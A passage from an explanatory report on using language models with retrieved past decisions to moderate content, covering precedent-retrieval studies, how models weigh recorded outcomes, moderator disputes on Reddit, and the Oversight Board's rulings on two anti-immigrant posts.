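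The rule makes it harder to suppress notes but easier to promote them. If X used the rule alongside its current system, one established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% in a simulation of X's main scorer alone. Five such accounts working together could get 17.7% of pending notes published, up from 4.0%. Requiring each note to pass even without one of its supporting ratings would reduce that share to 11.9%, but also cut the number of added notes to 19,927 and the median lead to about ten minutes.

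## Whether past decisions help a model decide

To follow the ads site's £40 ruling, a reviewer first has to know that it exists. On a platform with millions of past decisions, software has to find the few that might matter for a new post. Retrieval usually does this in four steps:

1. An embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector, processes the post from every stored decision. The platform saves each vector with the outcome.
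2. When a new post arrives, the same model turns it into a vector.
3. Software compares this vector with the stored ones and picks the closest few.
4. The software copies those posts and their outcomes into the prompt, next to the written policy if there is one, and the language model decides the new post.

Developers train embedding models so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

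cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two. If the kitten ad is (3, 4), the old £40 cat ad is (4, 3) and an ad for a sofa is (4, −3), then the kitten ad has a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 with the cat ad and 0 with the sofa. The software would retrieve the cat ad.

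### Similar posts with different outcomes

These steps don't check whether the old case is similar to the new one in the way that matters for the decision, so two kitten ads with very different vet's bills would get almost the same vector.

The Bluesky test set gives some idea of how often this happens. Majumdar and colleagues picked the 1,000 unmoderated posts that most resembled ones Bluesky had moderated, and judged that only 34.6% of them broke the rules.

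Changing what goes into the vector can help. *Case as Judge* tested this at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, on posts that stir up hostility between men and women. With vectors made from the raw posts, the system caught 64.6% of violations. Summarising each post first raised this to 72.5%, though a summary can lose the phrase that makes a post a violation. The best version caught 85.2%. It used a specially trained model to copy out the riskiest passages word for word and add the post's topic, main claim and type of expression.

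After retrieval, that system decides by vote, without a language model. Each of the 16 nearest cases gets one vote for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post, and a post with no qualifying case goes to a person. When the policy changes, the platform relabels the stored cases instead of retraining a model. After new exceptions changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts, the system's average recall across four risk levels fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%, while a fine-tuned model's fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. People still had to relabel the affected cases.

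A vote also gives a new post the majority label of its 16 neighbours even when the post differs from all of them in one decisive respect, such as a missing receipt. A language model given the cases should in principle be able to notice the difference.

### Adding precedents to the rules

A test of whether precedents help should change only the precedents. Mazzoni and Failla separated three things that a moderation prompt may contain: the written rules, five retrieved precedents, and the list of answers the model can choose from. For Reddit comments, they took precedents only from the same community and never from the discussion they were testing. The table shows how often each model named the correct rule or correctly answered "no rules broken" when it could choose from all the rules.

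| Test | Model | Rules only | Rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | Jev | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| PluRule, six largest communities | Laya | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| PluRule, full test set | Jev | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| PluRule, full test set | Laya | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| HateModerate | Jev | 29.4% | 51.6% |
| HateModerate | Laya | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Precedents clearly helped Jev. In the six large communities, it named the correct rule for 62.3% of violating comments with precedents, up from 37.1% without them, and it correctly cleared almost the same share of acceptable comments. These precedents could include other comments from the same test, but the gain was about as large when Mazzoni and Failla drew precedents only from the separate training data and used a longer form of the prompt.

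Whether a post stays up usually matters more to users than which rule the platform cites, but Jev improved less at deciding whether content broke any rule. In the six communities, its accuracy on this decision rose from 64.4% to 71.1%. On HateModerate, it rose from 71.2% to 76.6%, which implies that Jev still wrongly flagged about half of the permitted sentences, down from about two-thirds.

On the full PluRule test, precedents were not most useful for rules whose meaning depends on a community's habits, such as a ban on low-effort posts, though they ought to be. With the longer prompt, Jev scored 38.1% on low-effort comments both with and without precedents, and its score on relevance rose only from 43.9% to 45.5%, though there were few comments of either kind. A likely reason precedents helped so little is that retrieval seldom found a suitable case. The five precedents included a violation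 of the correct rule for 52% of uncivil comments, but only 19% of low-effort ones and 9% of irrelevant ones.

Laya's results are a reason not to assume that every model can use precedents. Mazzoni and Failla also asked it whether posts were offensive, without giving it a policy. On one set of tweets, adding five labelled examples raised the share it called offensive from 34% to 74% and lowered its accuracy from 74.5% to 52.9%. On another dataset, it called 97% of posts offensive.

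### Shorter lists of answers

Retrieval can also change a score by changing which answers are available. In some tests, Mazzoni and Failla offered the model only the rules that the retrieved violations had broken, plus "no rules broken". Jev scored 58.3% on the full PluRule test with precedents and this short list but no rule descriptions, compared with 53.6% with every rule available.

The apparent improvement came from clearing more comments. Per 100 comments, half of them violations, Jev named the correct rule for about 22 violations and cleared about 32 acceptable comments when given the full list. With the short list, it named the correct rule for only 13 and cleared 45. The model cannot choose the broken rule if it isn't on the list, and a shorter list leaves fewer alternatives to "no rules broken". If none of the five precedents is a violation, "no rules broken" is the only option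 left, and the system doesn't need to run the model.

In the six large communities, the short list did less harm. Jev cleared more of the acceptable comments and still named the right rule for about 64% of violations, presumably because retrieval had more past cases to draw on. But a platform that reports one accuracy figure for a system with retrieval should also say which answers the model could give and how many violations it caught.

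### Accepting only confident decisions

Jev and Laya give each choice a confidence score between 0 and 1. A platform could act automatically on high-scoring decisions and send the rest to people. The table shows how this would work for Jev at a threshold of 0.8. Jev had both the rules and precedents in the first two rows, and only precedents in the last two. The Bluesky row covers only whether a post was acceptable.

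| Test | Accuracy, all decisions | Share at or above 0.8 | Accuracy of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% |
| PluRule, full test set | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |
| HateModerate | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% |
| Bluesky posts | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |

The scores help decide which posts people should see first, but they don't make the remaining decisions safe to automate. In the six communities, the platform would handle 45 of every 100 comments automatically and get about nine of them wrong, although in some of those cases it would cite the wrong rule but take the right action. Laya reached 0.8 on only 2% of comments there, and about half of those answers were wrong.

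Both models return a choice and probabilities, without written reasoning. A moderator can read the five past cases in the prompt but can't tell whether Jev followed one of them, treated it as different from the new case, or ignored all five. The experiments therefore show that including precedents improved Jev's answers, but not whether Jev decided new cases by comparing them with the precedents.

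### Precedents instead of rules

Majumdar and colleagues compared the two kinds of guidance by giving models either Bluesky's full policy or a set of its past decisions as examples. The best results were almost equal. On random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with examples. Most of the open models did better with the policy. Many of the examples contained images, which made the prompts much longer. Gemma 4 ran more than six times slower with examples than with the full policy.

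Typical examples of each kind of violation worked best. Retrieving the past violations most similar to the new post gave much worse results, and the models flagged too many posts, especially for rudeness.

This seems to contradict Mazzoni and Failla, who used a text version of the same Bluesky posts and found that the five nearest cases raised Jev's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7%. One probable explanation is that the retrieved cases had a different mix of outcomes. Mazzoni and Failla's five cases could include acceptable posts that were similar to the new one. Majumdar and colleagues retrieved ten moderated posts for every type of violation and added only ten safe posts, which were not chosen for similarity. A model that sees dozens of similar violations and no similar post that stayed up gets little help in telling the two apart. Many platforms keep better records of posts they removed than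 of posts they reviewed and left up, so they would need to start recording the latter.

### Making the precedents binding

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tried a procedure closer to legal practice, with both people and a language model. Software retrieved 15 past decisions for each new post, and the person or model marked each as a precedent or not applicable. A fixed rule then set the decision to the most common outcome among the chosen precedents, using the closest case to break ties.

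They tested this on moderation decisions from three Reddit communities, and on toxic-post ratings from two groups of people with different experiences of online abuse. In four of these five groups, decisions based on precedents matched the original ones significantly better than decisions based on written rules did. The gain was 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for the model, GPT-4 Turbo. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where users judge one another's personal disputes and moderators tend to be lenient in doubtful cases.

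Chen and Zhang also asked people for their own verdicts after they read the 15 cases. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts based on written rules. Verdicts improved only when the fixed rule turned the chosen precedents into a decision. So people were reasonably good at recognising which past cases were relevant, but reading those cases did little to improve their own judgment. The opposite happened in r/AmItheAsshole, where free verdicts beat verdicts based on the written rules by 20 points.

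The samples were small. The human result for r/Coronavirus, for example, rests on ten comments. The measure of success also favours precedent. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done, even if they had made a mistake, and their other decisions are a good guide to that.

Another problem with the model's version is that its prompt showed the outcome of each past case while asking whether the case was relevant. A model could decide on the new post first and then mark as relevant the cases that support its decision. A simple way to test for this would be to hide the outcomes until the model had chosen its precedents.

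### Following a precedent or copying its outcome

If a model gives the same answer as the precedents in its prompt, it may have compared the cases, or it may just have repeated the outcome. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by changing the recorded outcomes and the facts independently. The models decided requests for refunds, repairs and insurance payments under written rules, not moderation cases, but a platform that puts past decisions next to its policy uses much the same setup.

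The researchers wrote 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. In one, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work but excludes minor inconveniences. For each request, the researchers also wrote three similar but weaker cases, which would not qualify under the policy, and three stronger ones, which would. For the hot water request, one weaker case was a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, and one stronger case was an apartment with no running water.

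Changing the recorded outcomes of past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points on average, even though its prompt included an instruction to decide by the written criteria. The table shows how often it approved the requests. Without any past cases, it approved 51.5%.

| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Beside stronger cases | Beside weaker cases |
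|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| Not shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Under Horty's result model, which uses only facts and outcomes, the company should approve a request if it approved a weaker one and deny it if it denied a stronger one. DeepSeek's approval rate is highest in the first case and lowest in the second, which pure copying would not explain.

The other two combinations should not determine the decision. For instance, the denial of a complaint about a crooked shower head leaves the hot water case open. But adding denials to the weaker cases cut approvals from 58.5% to 32.1%. A model that reasoned only as Horty describes would not have changed its approval rate, so DeepSeek was at least partly copying past decisions. The comparison is rough because some of the stronger cases depended on a different part of the policy from the request.

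Warnings reduced the effect of the recorded outcomes but didn't eliminate it. A prompt warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria take precedence reduced it from 39 points to 22. An instruction not to rely on past decisions reduced it only to 29. In a separate test with fictional policies, letting DeepSeek reason in writing before answering reduced the effect from 55 points to 38.

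#### Differences between models

Yao and colleagues gave the same requests to six other models. In the table, "outcomes" is the change in approvals when the recorded outcomes of past cases switch from deny to approve. "Facts" is the change in approvals when stronger past cases replace weaker ones and the prompt shows no outcomes. The second figure in each cell is from a version where the past cases differed from the request only on the criterion that made the request a close call.

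| Model | Outcomes (points) | Facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 / +51.9 | −23.8 / −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 / +31.3 | −22.1 / −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 / +23.1 | −27.2 / −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 / −3.6 | −19.0 / −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 / +36.4 | −19.5 / −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 / +2.3 | −12.8 / −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 / −7.9 | −27.2 / −41.0 |

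Four of the seven models (DeepSeek, Haiku, Sonnet and Luna) followed the recorded outcomes. The study found no such effect for Opus, Terra and Sol, and Sol moved slightly away from the outcomes in one version. Not following the outcomes was consistent with the prompt, which asked the models to decide by the written criteria. These three models might still follow precedent if a platform told them it was binding.

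The facts of the past cases influenced all of the Claude and GPT models. A request seemed less serious to them when the past cases were more serious, which is the opposite of what one might expect. Ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience next to an apartment with no water at all, but like a serious fault next to a crooked shower head. The models may have been noting what the request lacked, as a careful judge might, or the stronger cases may have raised their standard for approval. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

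Past cases can make a good model's decisions worse even when those cases were decided correctly. Three people who had not written the cases agreed on answers for 39 of the requests, using only the policy. When a keyword search retrieved past cases with outcomes that fitted the policy, Opus's agreement with those answers was 20 points lower than without past cases, and Sol's was 15 points lower. A moderation model might similarly allow a nasty insult because the retrieved posts were much nastier. Nobody has tested this in moderation, and the study used only close calls, which were chosen because DeepSeek was unsure of them.

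### Precedent against sympathy

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal with only one precedent to follow. The model upheld the conviction about 22 percentage points less often when the precedent pointed towards reversal than when it supported the conviction. The model followed the precedent only to a degree, since it upheld the conviction roughly three-quarters of the time even when the precedent pointed towards reversal.

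When sympathy for a remorseful defendant conflicted with a precedent supporting conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while most human judges who faced the same combination reversed it. This consistency could be an advantage for a platform that wants uniform rulings, but it would be less desirable if the defendant's remorse were a fact that the precedent should have taken into account.

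The result did not hold under every prompt. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to consider sympathy, sympathy still didn't affect its decisions, but precedent no longer did either. Most of the newer models they tried also followed precedent. GPT-4.1 followed it at one randomness setting and went against it at another. Llama 4 Scout responded to both precedent and sympathy. A platform therefore can't assume that precedent will have the same effect after it changes the model, prompt or settings.

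### Working out the rules from the decisions

Past decisions can also show what a community's moderators enforce in practice. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each of 97 Reddit communities on comments from 2016 and 2017, some of which moderators had removed.

During training, each model cuts a comment at random into a phrase and the remaining text. It scores both pieces separately and adds the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment:

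P(removed) = softmax(score(phrase) + score(remainder)).

Softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities. Because the model learns to score fragments, the researchers can give it a phrase by itself and estimate how strongly that phrase is associated with removal in that community.

The phrase "do you speak english" scored 0.94 in r/politics, where users were accusing one another of being Russian spies, compared with an average of 0.59 across communities. "Trump" scored 1.00 in r/Games but only 0.58 in r/politics, where the subject was hard to avoid. So two communities that both tell users to "be civil" and stay on topic can enforce very different rules.

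Written rules did not capture all of this. ChatGPT had an average F1 of 0.70 when given only the community's name and 0.68 when also given the official rules. A classifier trained on the community's own decisions scored 0.81. In r/fantasyfootball, the rules raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, still far below the classifier's 0.82. This was an old version of ChatGPT, and a current model would probably make better use of the rules.

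A table of phrases is easier to inspect than a classifier, but it shows only which phrases are associated with removal, not why moderators removed the comments. "Asian man" scored 0.96 in r/Games. Moderators may have removed only racist jokes, or they may also have removed harmless comments that mentioned Asian men. Someone would have to read the comments to find out. The comments that stayed up also came from only two months, while the removed ones came from almost a year, so a phrase could score highly partly because of when people used it.

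If a platform finds that its decisions follow an unwritten rule, it can either add the rule to the policy or tell reviewers to stop applying it. Putting the old decisions into a prompt passes the unwritten rule on to the model without the platform making that choice.

### Repeating old mistakes

Mazzoni and Failla warn that retrieving past decisions may reproduce their inconsistency and bias. Yao and colleagues tested a version of this by reversing every outcome in a store of past cases and letting a keyword search choose which cases DeepSeek saw. DeepSeek's approval rate moved 25 percentage points towards the wrong outcomes, and it still moved 16 points when the store contained no near-copies of the request. They detected no such shift in Opus or Sol.

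Duplicate cases make errors in the stored decisions more harmful. Suppose 16% of stored decisions are wrong, roughly the share of Bluesky's labels that Majumdar and colleagues rejected. If errors are independent, at least three of five retrieved cases will be wrong only about 3% of the time. If the five cases are copies of one post with the same label, they will all be wrong 16% of the time. *Case as Judge* recommends keeping near-identical cases out of the store for this reason. It also recommends storing similar numbers of cases for each label, because otherwise a label can win votes just by being common.

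The danger grows if a platform adds the model's own verdicts to the store. An early mistake then becomes a precedent for the next similar post, and the verdict on that post becomes another precedent. The Colombian cartoon in Meta's image bank caused wrongful removals of exact copies, but a mistaken precedent could also affect posts that only resemble the original.

A platform can limit the harm from wrong past decisions by storing only those that policy experts or an appellate body have checked, along with the reasons and the version of the policy that applied. Before relying on a new model, it can also test the model with Yao and colleagues' method, reversing the outcomes of some stored cases and counting how many verdicts change. If many change, errors in the stored cases will matter a great deal. If few change, the platform should check whether the precedents are helping, because they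 make every decision slower and more expensive.

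## Hard cases

Experts who know the policy and the facts can still disagree about some posts, even when a platform has stored thousands of checked decisions. Other posts only seem hard, and would be easy to decide if someone supplied a missing fact or rewrote a sentence of the policy.

### Why some posts are hard to judge

The ads site's rule against "payment" was hard to apply because it was vague. A better model would not have solved this, because the text did not contain an answer. The site's policy writers could have added one in a sentence.

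Sometimes the policy is clear enough, but the post doesn't contain the information needed to apply it. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, quote a Reddit comment that begins "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" Moderators removed it, though its wording breaks no obvious rule. They may have known something about the discussion or the user, and a model would need the same information to reach the same decision.

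Better models are more likely to help with coded language, which attacks a group without naming it. A Facebook cartoon about the Croatian town of Knin portrayed ethnic Serbs as rats. According to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, Croatian-speaking reviewers assessed it about 40 times, found no violation and never escalated it. Meta later decided that the cartoon violated the spirit of its hate speech policy but not the letter, so the reviewers may have understood the cartoon but thought the policy did not cover it. The Oversight Board told Meta to make clear that the policy covers implicit references to a group if people would reasonably understand them. That change would help only reviewers who recognize the reference.

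Posts with reclaimed slurs are often hard to judge because the moderator doesn't know whether the author belongs to the group the slur targets. Chance and Chang used the judgments of community members as ground truth, but those members were asked a question that began "Suppose the author is in-group." A platform often cannot assume this, so a model that flags the post may only lack information the community members were given. Many of these cases are not hard once someone reviews them properly. In 2026, the Oversight Board took up five posts that used slurs in a self-referential or positive way. Meta had removed all five, and it reversed those decisions after the Board selected the posts.

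None of these remedies works when people agree on the facts and the policy's wording but weigh the values differently. In 2020, a Dutch Facebook user posted a video of a child meeting two adults in blackface, dressed as the traditional character Zwarte Piet. Meta's policy expressly banned blackface, and the Oversight Board upheld the removal. The dispute was over whether a ban on a popular custom was justified when the user meant no harm. A model can lay out the arguments on each side, but someone still has to choose between them.

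### How often moderators overrule one another

Some Reddit communities publish a log of everything their moderators do. Alipour and colleagues collected five years of these logs from 24 communities, with about 4.3 million approvals and removals, all from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They called a case disputed if two or more moderators took opposite actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions.

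This figure only approximates the rate at which experts disagree. Many of the reversals only corrected crude software. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because "tren" was on its list for a ban on transgender topics. When a bot acted first and a person last, 93% of the sequences were a removal followed directly by an approval. On the other hand, a log shows a disagreement only if a second moderator looks at the post and acts, so it misses cases where a colleague would have decided differently but never stepped in. The researchers also chose communities with plenty of disputes, and most were political or controversial.

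The share of disputes that were between people is unclear. Cases with no bot made up 54% of disputed actions, but 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a person. Both figures can be right only if disputes between people involved far more actions on average than disputes with a bot.

When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign that experts correct less experienced moderators. It could also mean that senior moderators make the final decision whether or not they are right.

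Disputes were more common where the decision depended on what a user intended. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Formatting rules, which need little interpretation, made up almost 11% of undisputed cases.

#### Models on disputed cases

The researchers then tested six models on 1,000 cases from each community. Half of the cases were disputed, and within each half the moderators had in the end approved as many comments as they had removed. The prompt contained the comment and the community's name, description and rules. An answer was correct if it matched the last action in the log. The table gives macro-F1, on which a coin toss would score at most 0.5.

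| Model | Undisputed, people only | Undisputed, bot involved | Disputed, people only | Disputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

The models did worse on disputes between people, as expected, but they were little better than chance on undisputed cases too. The results are therefore poor evidence that models fail only on hard cases. The models did just as badly when a bot had acted and nobody had objected. Some of those bot decisions may have been mistakes that no moderator noticed, in which case a model that judged the comment correctly would have been marked wrong.

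To measure how much the comment itself reveals, Alipour and colleagues used pointwise V-information. They trained a classifier on most of the cases and had it predict the outcome of the rest. For a comment x with final outcome y, the measure is

PVI = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y),

where p(y | x) is the probability the classifier gives the correct outcome after reading the comment, and p(y) is how common that outcome is overall. If approvals and removals are equally common, the second term is −1. A comment whose outcome the classifier predicts with 90% confidence then scores about 0.85. One removed comment, which described something as "a good experiment", scored −2.89, so the classifier had given removal a probability of only about 7%.

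Disputes between people scored lower on this measure than undisputed human decisions. Alipour and colleagues conclude that these cases are inherently harder and that better models may not be enough. The first claim is too strong, because the measure depends on the classifier. They used RoBERTa-large, which is small by current standards, and gave it only the comment. A low score shows that this classifier could get little information from the comment's wording. A stronger model might get more, and the thread or the user's history might provide the missing information. On PluRule, however, adding the discussion and other details raised GPT-5.2's score by less than three points.

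#### Removals and approvals

In the disputed cases, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with moderators' removals more often than with their approvals. Alipour and colleagues estimated this with a statistical model that accounted for the comment's difficulty and topic, the moderator's experience and the community. For a comment of average difficulty, the coefficients imply that Llama agreed with about 53% of removals and 49% of approvals, a small but statistically clear gap.

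The study does not establish the cause. One possibility is that a removed comment often contains something visibly offensive, while the reason for approving a comment, such as a running joke in the community, lies outside the comment itself. Random answers would explain the numbers equally well, since a model that ignored the comments and answered "remove" 52% of the time would match 52% of removals and 48% of approvals. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how often Llama answered "remove" overall.

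Difficulty and community both affected agreement more than the type of action did. Agreement was about 46% in a community one standard deviation below the average and 60% in a community one standard deviation above it.

### GPT-4 and the Oversight Board

Moderation logs record what moderators decided but seldom their reasons. The Oversight Board, by contrast, publishes long, reasoned decisions. In *GPT4 v the Oversight Board*, Suzor and Nelson (2024) tested GPT-4 against the Board's hate speech rulings. Suzor, a Board member since 2020, knows these rulings well.

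Suzor and Nelson chose hate speech because older classifiers tend to miss politely worded hatred and to flag people who quote or answer it. They wanted a chain of prompts, where the model answers a series of smaller questions and each answer feeds into the next, that could separate hate speech from reclaimed language, counterspeech, and content that is harmful but permitted. They broke the policy into steps, asked the model to reason before answering, and added some of its important failures to the prompt as examples. They revised the chain until it gave consistently good results on the Board's existing decisions.

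The researchers didn't have the original posts, so they worked from the Board's public summaries. The project's page, *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators*, explains that they cut out the Board's interpretation where they could. For a case about violence against women, they had ChatGPT turn the Board's description of a video into an invented transcript. The summaries may still have given hints, because the Board tends to describe the details it found important.

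The method also used repeated sampling, running the same prompt on each post 12 or 16 times. If a model answers a post correctly in 70% of runs, a majority vote over 15 runs will be right about 95% of the time, but if it answers correctly in only 30% of runs, the vote will be right about 5% of the time. Voting therefore reduces random variation but makes a wrong answer more likely on posts the model usually misreads. The page calls the method "best-of-16" but doesn't explain how the final answer was chosen. Picking the run that best matched the Board would not be a fair test.

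On their project site, Suzor and Nelson report that they approximated the Board's result in 13 of the 15 hate speech decisions released up to late 2023. They call this a surprisingly good result on a small sample, and say they are not trying to reproduce the Board's deliberation. They also doubt that the Board decided every case correctly.

#### What 13 out of 15 shows

A system that matches 13 of 15 decisions scores 87%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%, so the system could be mediocre or excellent.

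Even that interval is too optimistic, because Suzor and Nelson refined the prompts on the same cases they used to test them. A prompt with a true accuracy of 75% would match at least 13 of 15 cases about 24% of the time by luck. If someone tried ten such prompts and the results were independent, there would be a 93% chance that at least one did this well. Variants of a prompt tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, so the effect would be smaller in practice, but nobody can tell how much smaller without a separate set of test cases, which Suzor and Nelson did not have. They say that their evaluation was mainly qualitative and that their exploratory method did not suit a large held-out test.

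GPT-4 may also have been trained on the Board's rulings or discussions of them, in which case it could have recalled a ruling without reasoning through the case. The Board published its first hate speech rulings in January 2021, and journalists and academics have discussed many of them since.

Another problem is that the Board usually overturns Meta's original decision, so someone who always guessed "overturned" would score well without reading the posts. The table shows how many of 15 cases that guess would be expected to get right, given the Board's overturn rate in different periods.

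| Period | Overturn rate | Expected score of the guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 75% of 12 decisions | 11.3 of 15 |
| Second half of 2023 | 82% | 12.3 of 15 |
| All of 2023 | About 90% of 53 decisions | 13.5 of 15 |

The first rate comes from Gizmodo, the second from the Oversight Board's *H2 2023 Transparency Report* (2024) and the third from the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board’s Impact on Meta* (2024). The 2023 figures include summary decisions, in which Meta had already admitted its mistake, so the 2022 rate is probably the fairest comparison. Using the 2022 rate, GPT-4 beat the guesser by about two cases.

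These rates cover every subject the Board deals with, and the rate for hate speech may differ. The Board upheld Meta in two of its first three hate speech decisions. The guesser also needs to know Meta's original decision, which GPT-4 may not have been given. A proper baseline would use the outcomes of the 15 cases themselves. Until someone publishes that comparison, 13 out of 15 is weak evidence that GPT-4 could apply the policy to hard cases.

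#### Newer models

Suzor and Nelson's site also gives results for four models from 2024. The first column is for a single prompt that asks the model to reason step by step, and the second is for a mix of eight "experts".

| Model | Step-by-step prompt | Mix of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.72 | 0.80 |

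Most of these scores are close to the guesser's. The mix raised three models' scores and lowered the best model's, but with about 15 cases, a ten-point gap is only one or two decisions.

All four models are long out of date, and no one appears to have published a rerun with a model from 2025 or 2026. Current models may do much better, but they are also more likely to have been trained on the rulings, so a rerun would need decisions issued after their training ended. Even a full year of rulings would give only a rough estimate of how often a model agrees with them. If a model matched 28 of the 32 standard decisions from 2024, the confidence interval for its agreement rate would be about 71% to 96%.

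Decisions from another appellate body, Appeals Centre Europe, might make a better test. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases about removed content that it could examine, so a model that always guessed the same outcome would be right only about half the time in those cases.

### Two posts about immigration

Scoring a model by its agreement with the Oversight Board treats the Board's majority as correct. The Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) is a good case for examining that assumption because it sets out Meta's view and a dissent as well as the majority's reasons.

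The Board considered two Facebook posts from the run-up to the European Parliament elections of June 2024. One was a meme posted by Confederation, a far-right Polish political alliance. It shows the prime minister, Donald Tusk, looking through a peephole as a Black man walks up behind him. The text reads, "I've brought the murzyn from the immigration pact." Many people consider *murzyn*, a Polish word for a Black person, derogatory. The post had about 170,000 recorded views.

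The other post came from a German page and showed an apparently AI-generated picture of a blonde woman holding up her hand. The text told people to stop coming to Germany because the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". In smaller type it gave the address of an article on the German parliament's website, "Non-German suspects in gang rapes". Users reported both posts for hate speech, but Meta left both up.

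#### The policy and Meta's reading

Meta bans slurs, which it defines as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" against people with a protected characteristic. It keeps a list of slurs for each market. In 2023, it considered adding *murzyn* but decided against it, reasoning that the word was historically neutral and that its similarity to other words could lead to wrongful removals.

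Meta protects immigrants less than racial or religious groups. It shields them only from the most severe attacks, such as the claim that they are sexual predators, and only if the post targets at least half the group. Under its unpublished guidance, reviewers should leave a post up when they can't tell whether it refers to more than half. Meta thought it unclear whether the German post meant all, most or some immigrants, so it left the post up.

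#### The majority and the minority

The majority of the Board ruled that Meta should remove both posts. It found that *murzyn* was a slur, citing the main Polish dictionaries and a 2020 statement by the Polish Language Council that the word is pejorative and should not be used in public. Several outside groups had made the same argument. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Recommendations and Comments on Oversight Board Cases regarding anti immigrant hate speech* (2024) says people in Poland regularly use *murzyn* to insult Black people. The majority reasoned that the German post accused immigrants in general because it used "gang rape specialists" without a qualifier such as "some".

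The minority accepted that *murzyn* may be offensive but wanted clearer evidence that the word inherently creates exclusion and intimidation. It also held that the German post did not state or imply that most immigrants are rapists, and pointed out that the article discusses the crime figures with some nuance.

The majority and minority disagreed about cumulative harm as well as the wording. The majority thought Meta could remove posts that add to a climate of hatred even if no single post is likely to cause violence, because it is too late to act once violence is imminent. The minority said this idea of harm was so elastic that it no longer required a post to cause anything. They also disagreed about how the election affected the Polish post. The majority thought a political party's large audience made the post more dangerous, while the minority gave more weight to voters seeing what parties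 actually say.

InnovationAus reported that Meta publicly welcomed that day's rulings to leave up or restore content, but did not comment on those requiring removals.

#### What a model could have done

A model given only the published policy would have to decide for itself how many immigrants the German post accuses. If it also had Meta's unpublished guidance and found the number unclear, it should leave the post up, which would count as an error when scored against the Board's decision. Giving the model more of Meta's instructions could therefore lower its score.

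A clearer policy could settle this part of the case either way. The Board recommended reversing the presumption, so that reviewers would remove such an attack unless it clearly referred to less than half the group. The German post would be easy to remove under that rule, just as it was easy to leave up under Meta's. But choosing between the two presumptions requires deciding whether it is worse to leave up an attack on all immigrants or to remove a complaint about some of them, which is what the Board disagreed about.

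### Disputes over the Board's rulings

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the decision in a commentary by a former Meta employee who had supported the Board's work. The commentary objects mainly to the procedure behind the ruling on the Polish post. Meta's regional teams already had a process for identifying slurs and had not found that people consistently used *murzyn* as one, yet the Board ruled that it was a slur and recommended that Meta add it to its list of Polish slurs.

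The commentary argues that the Board read the German post in the most hostile way possible. It cites German government statistics showing that non-Germans made up 46% to 56% of gang rape suspects but about 13% or less of the population. On a more charitable reading, the user was saying that Germany's asylum policy had let in more people who commit these crimes. The commentary also predicts that the reversed presumption would lead Meta to remove a lot of political speech, and complains that the Board had read women's posts about men charitably in earlier cases.

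The statistics make the charitable reading more plausible, but they do not settle whether the post violates the policy. That depends on what share of immigrants the user is accusing, and the statistics measure the share of gang rape suspects who are foreign. A group can be heavily over-represented among suspects even though almost none of its members commit the crime. What the user meant by "specialists" is still open to interpretation.

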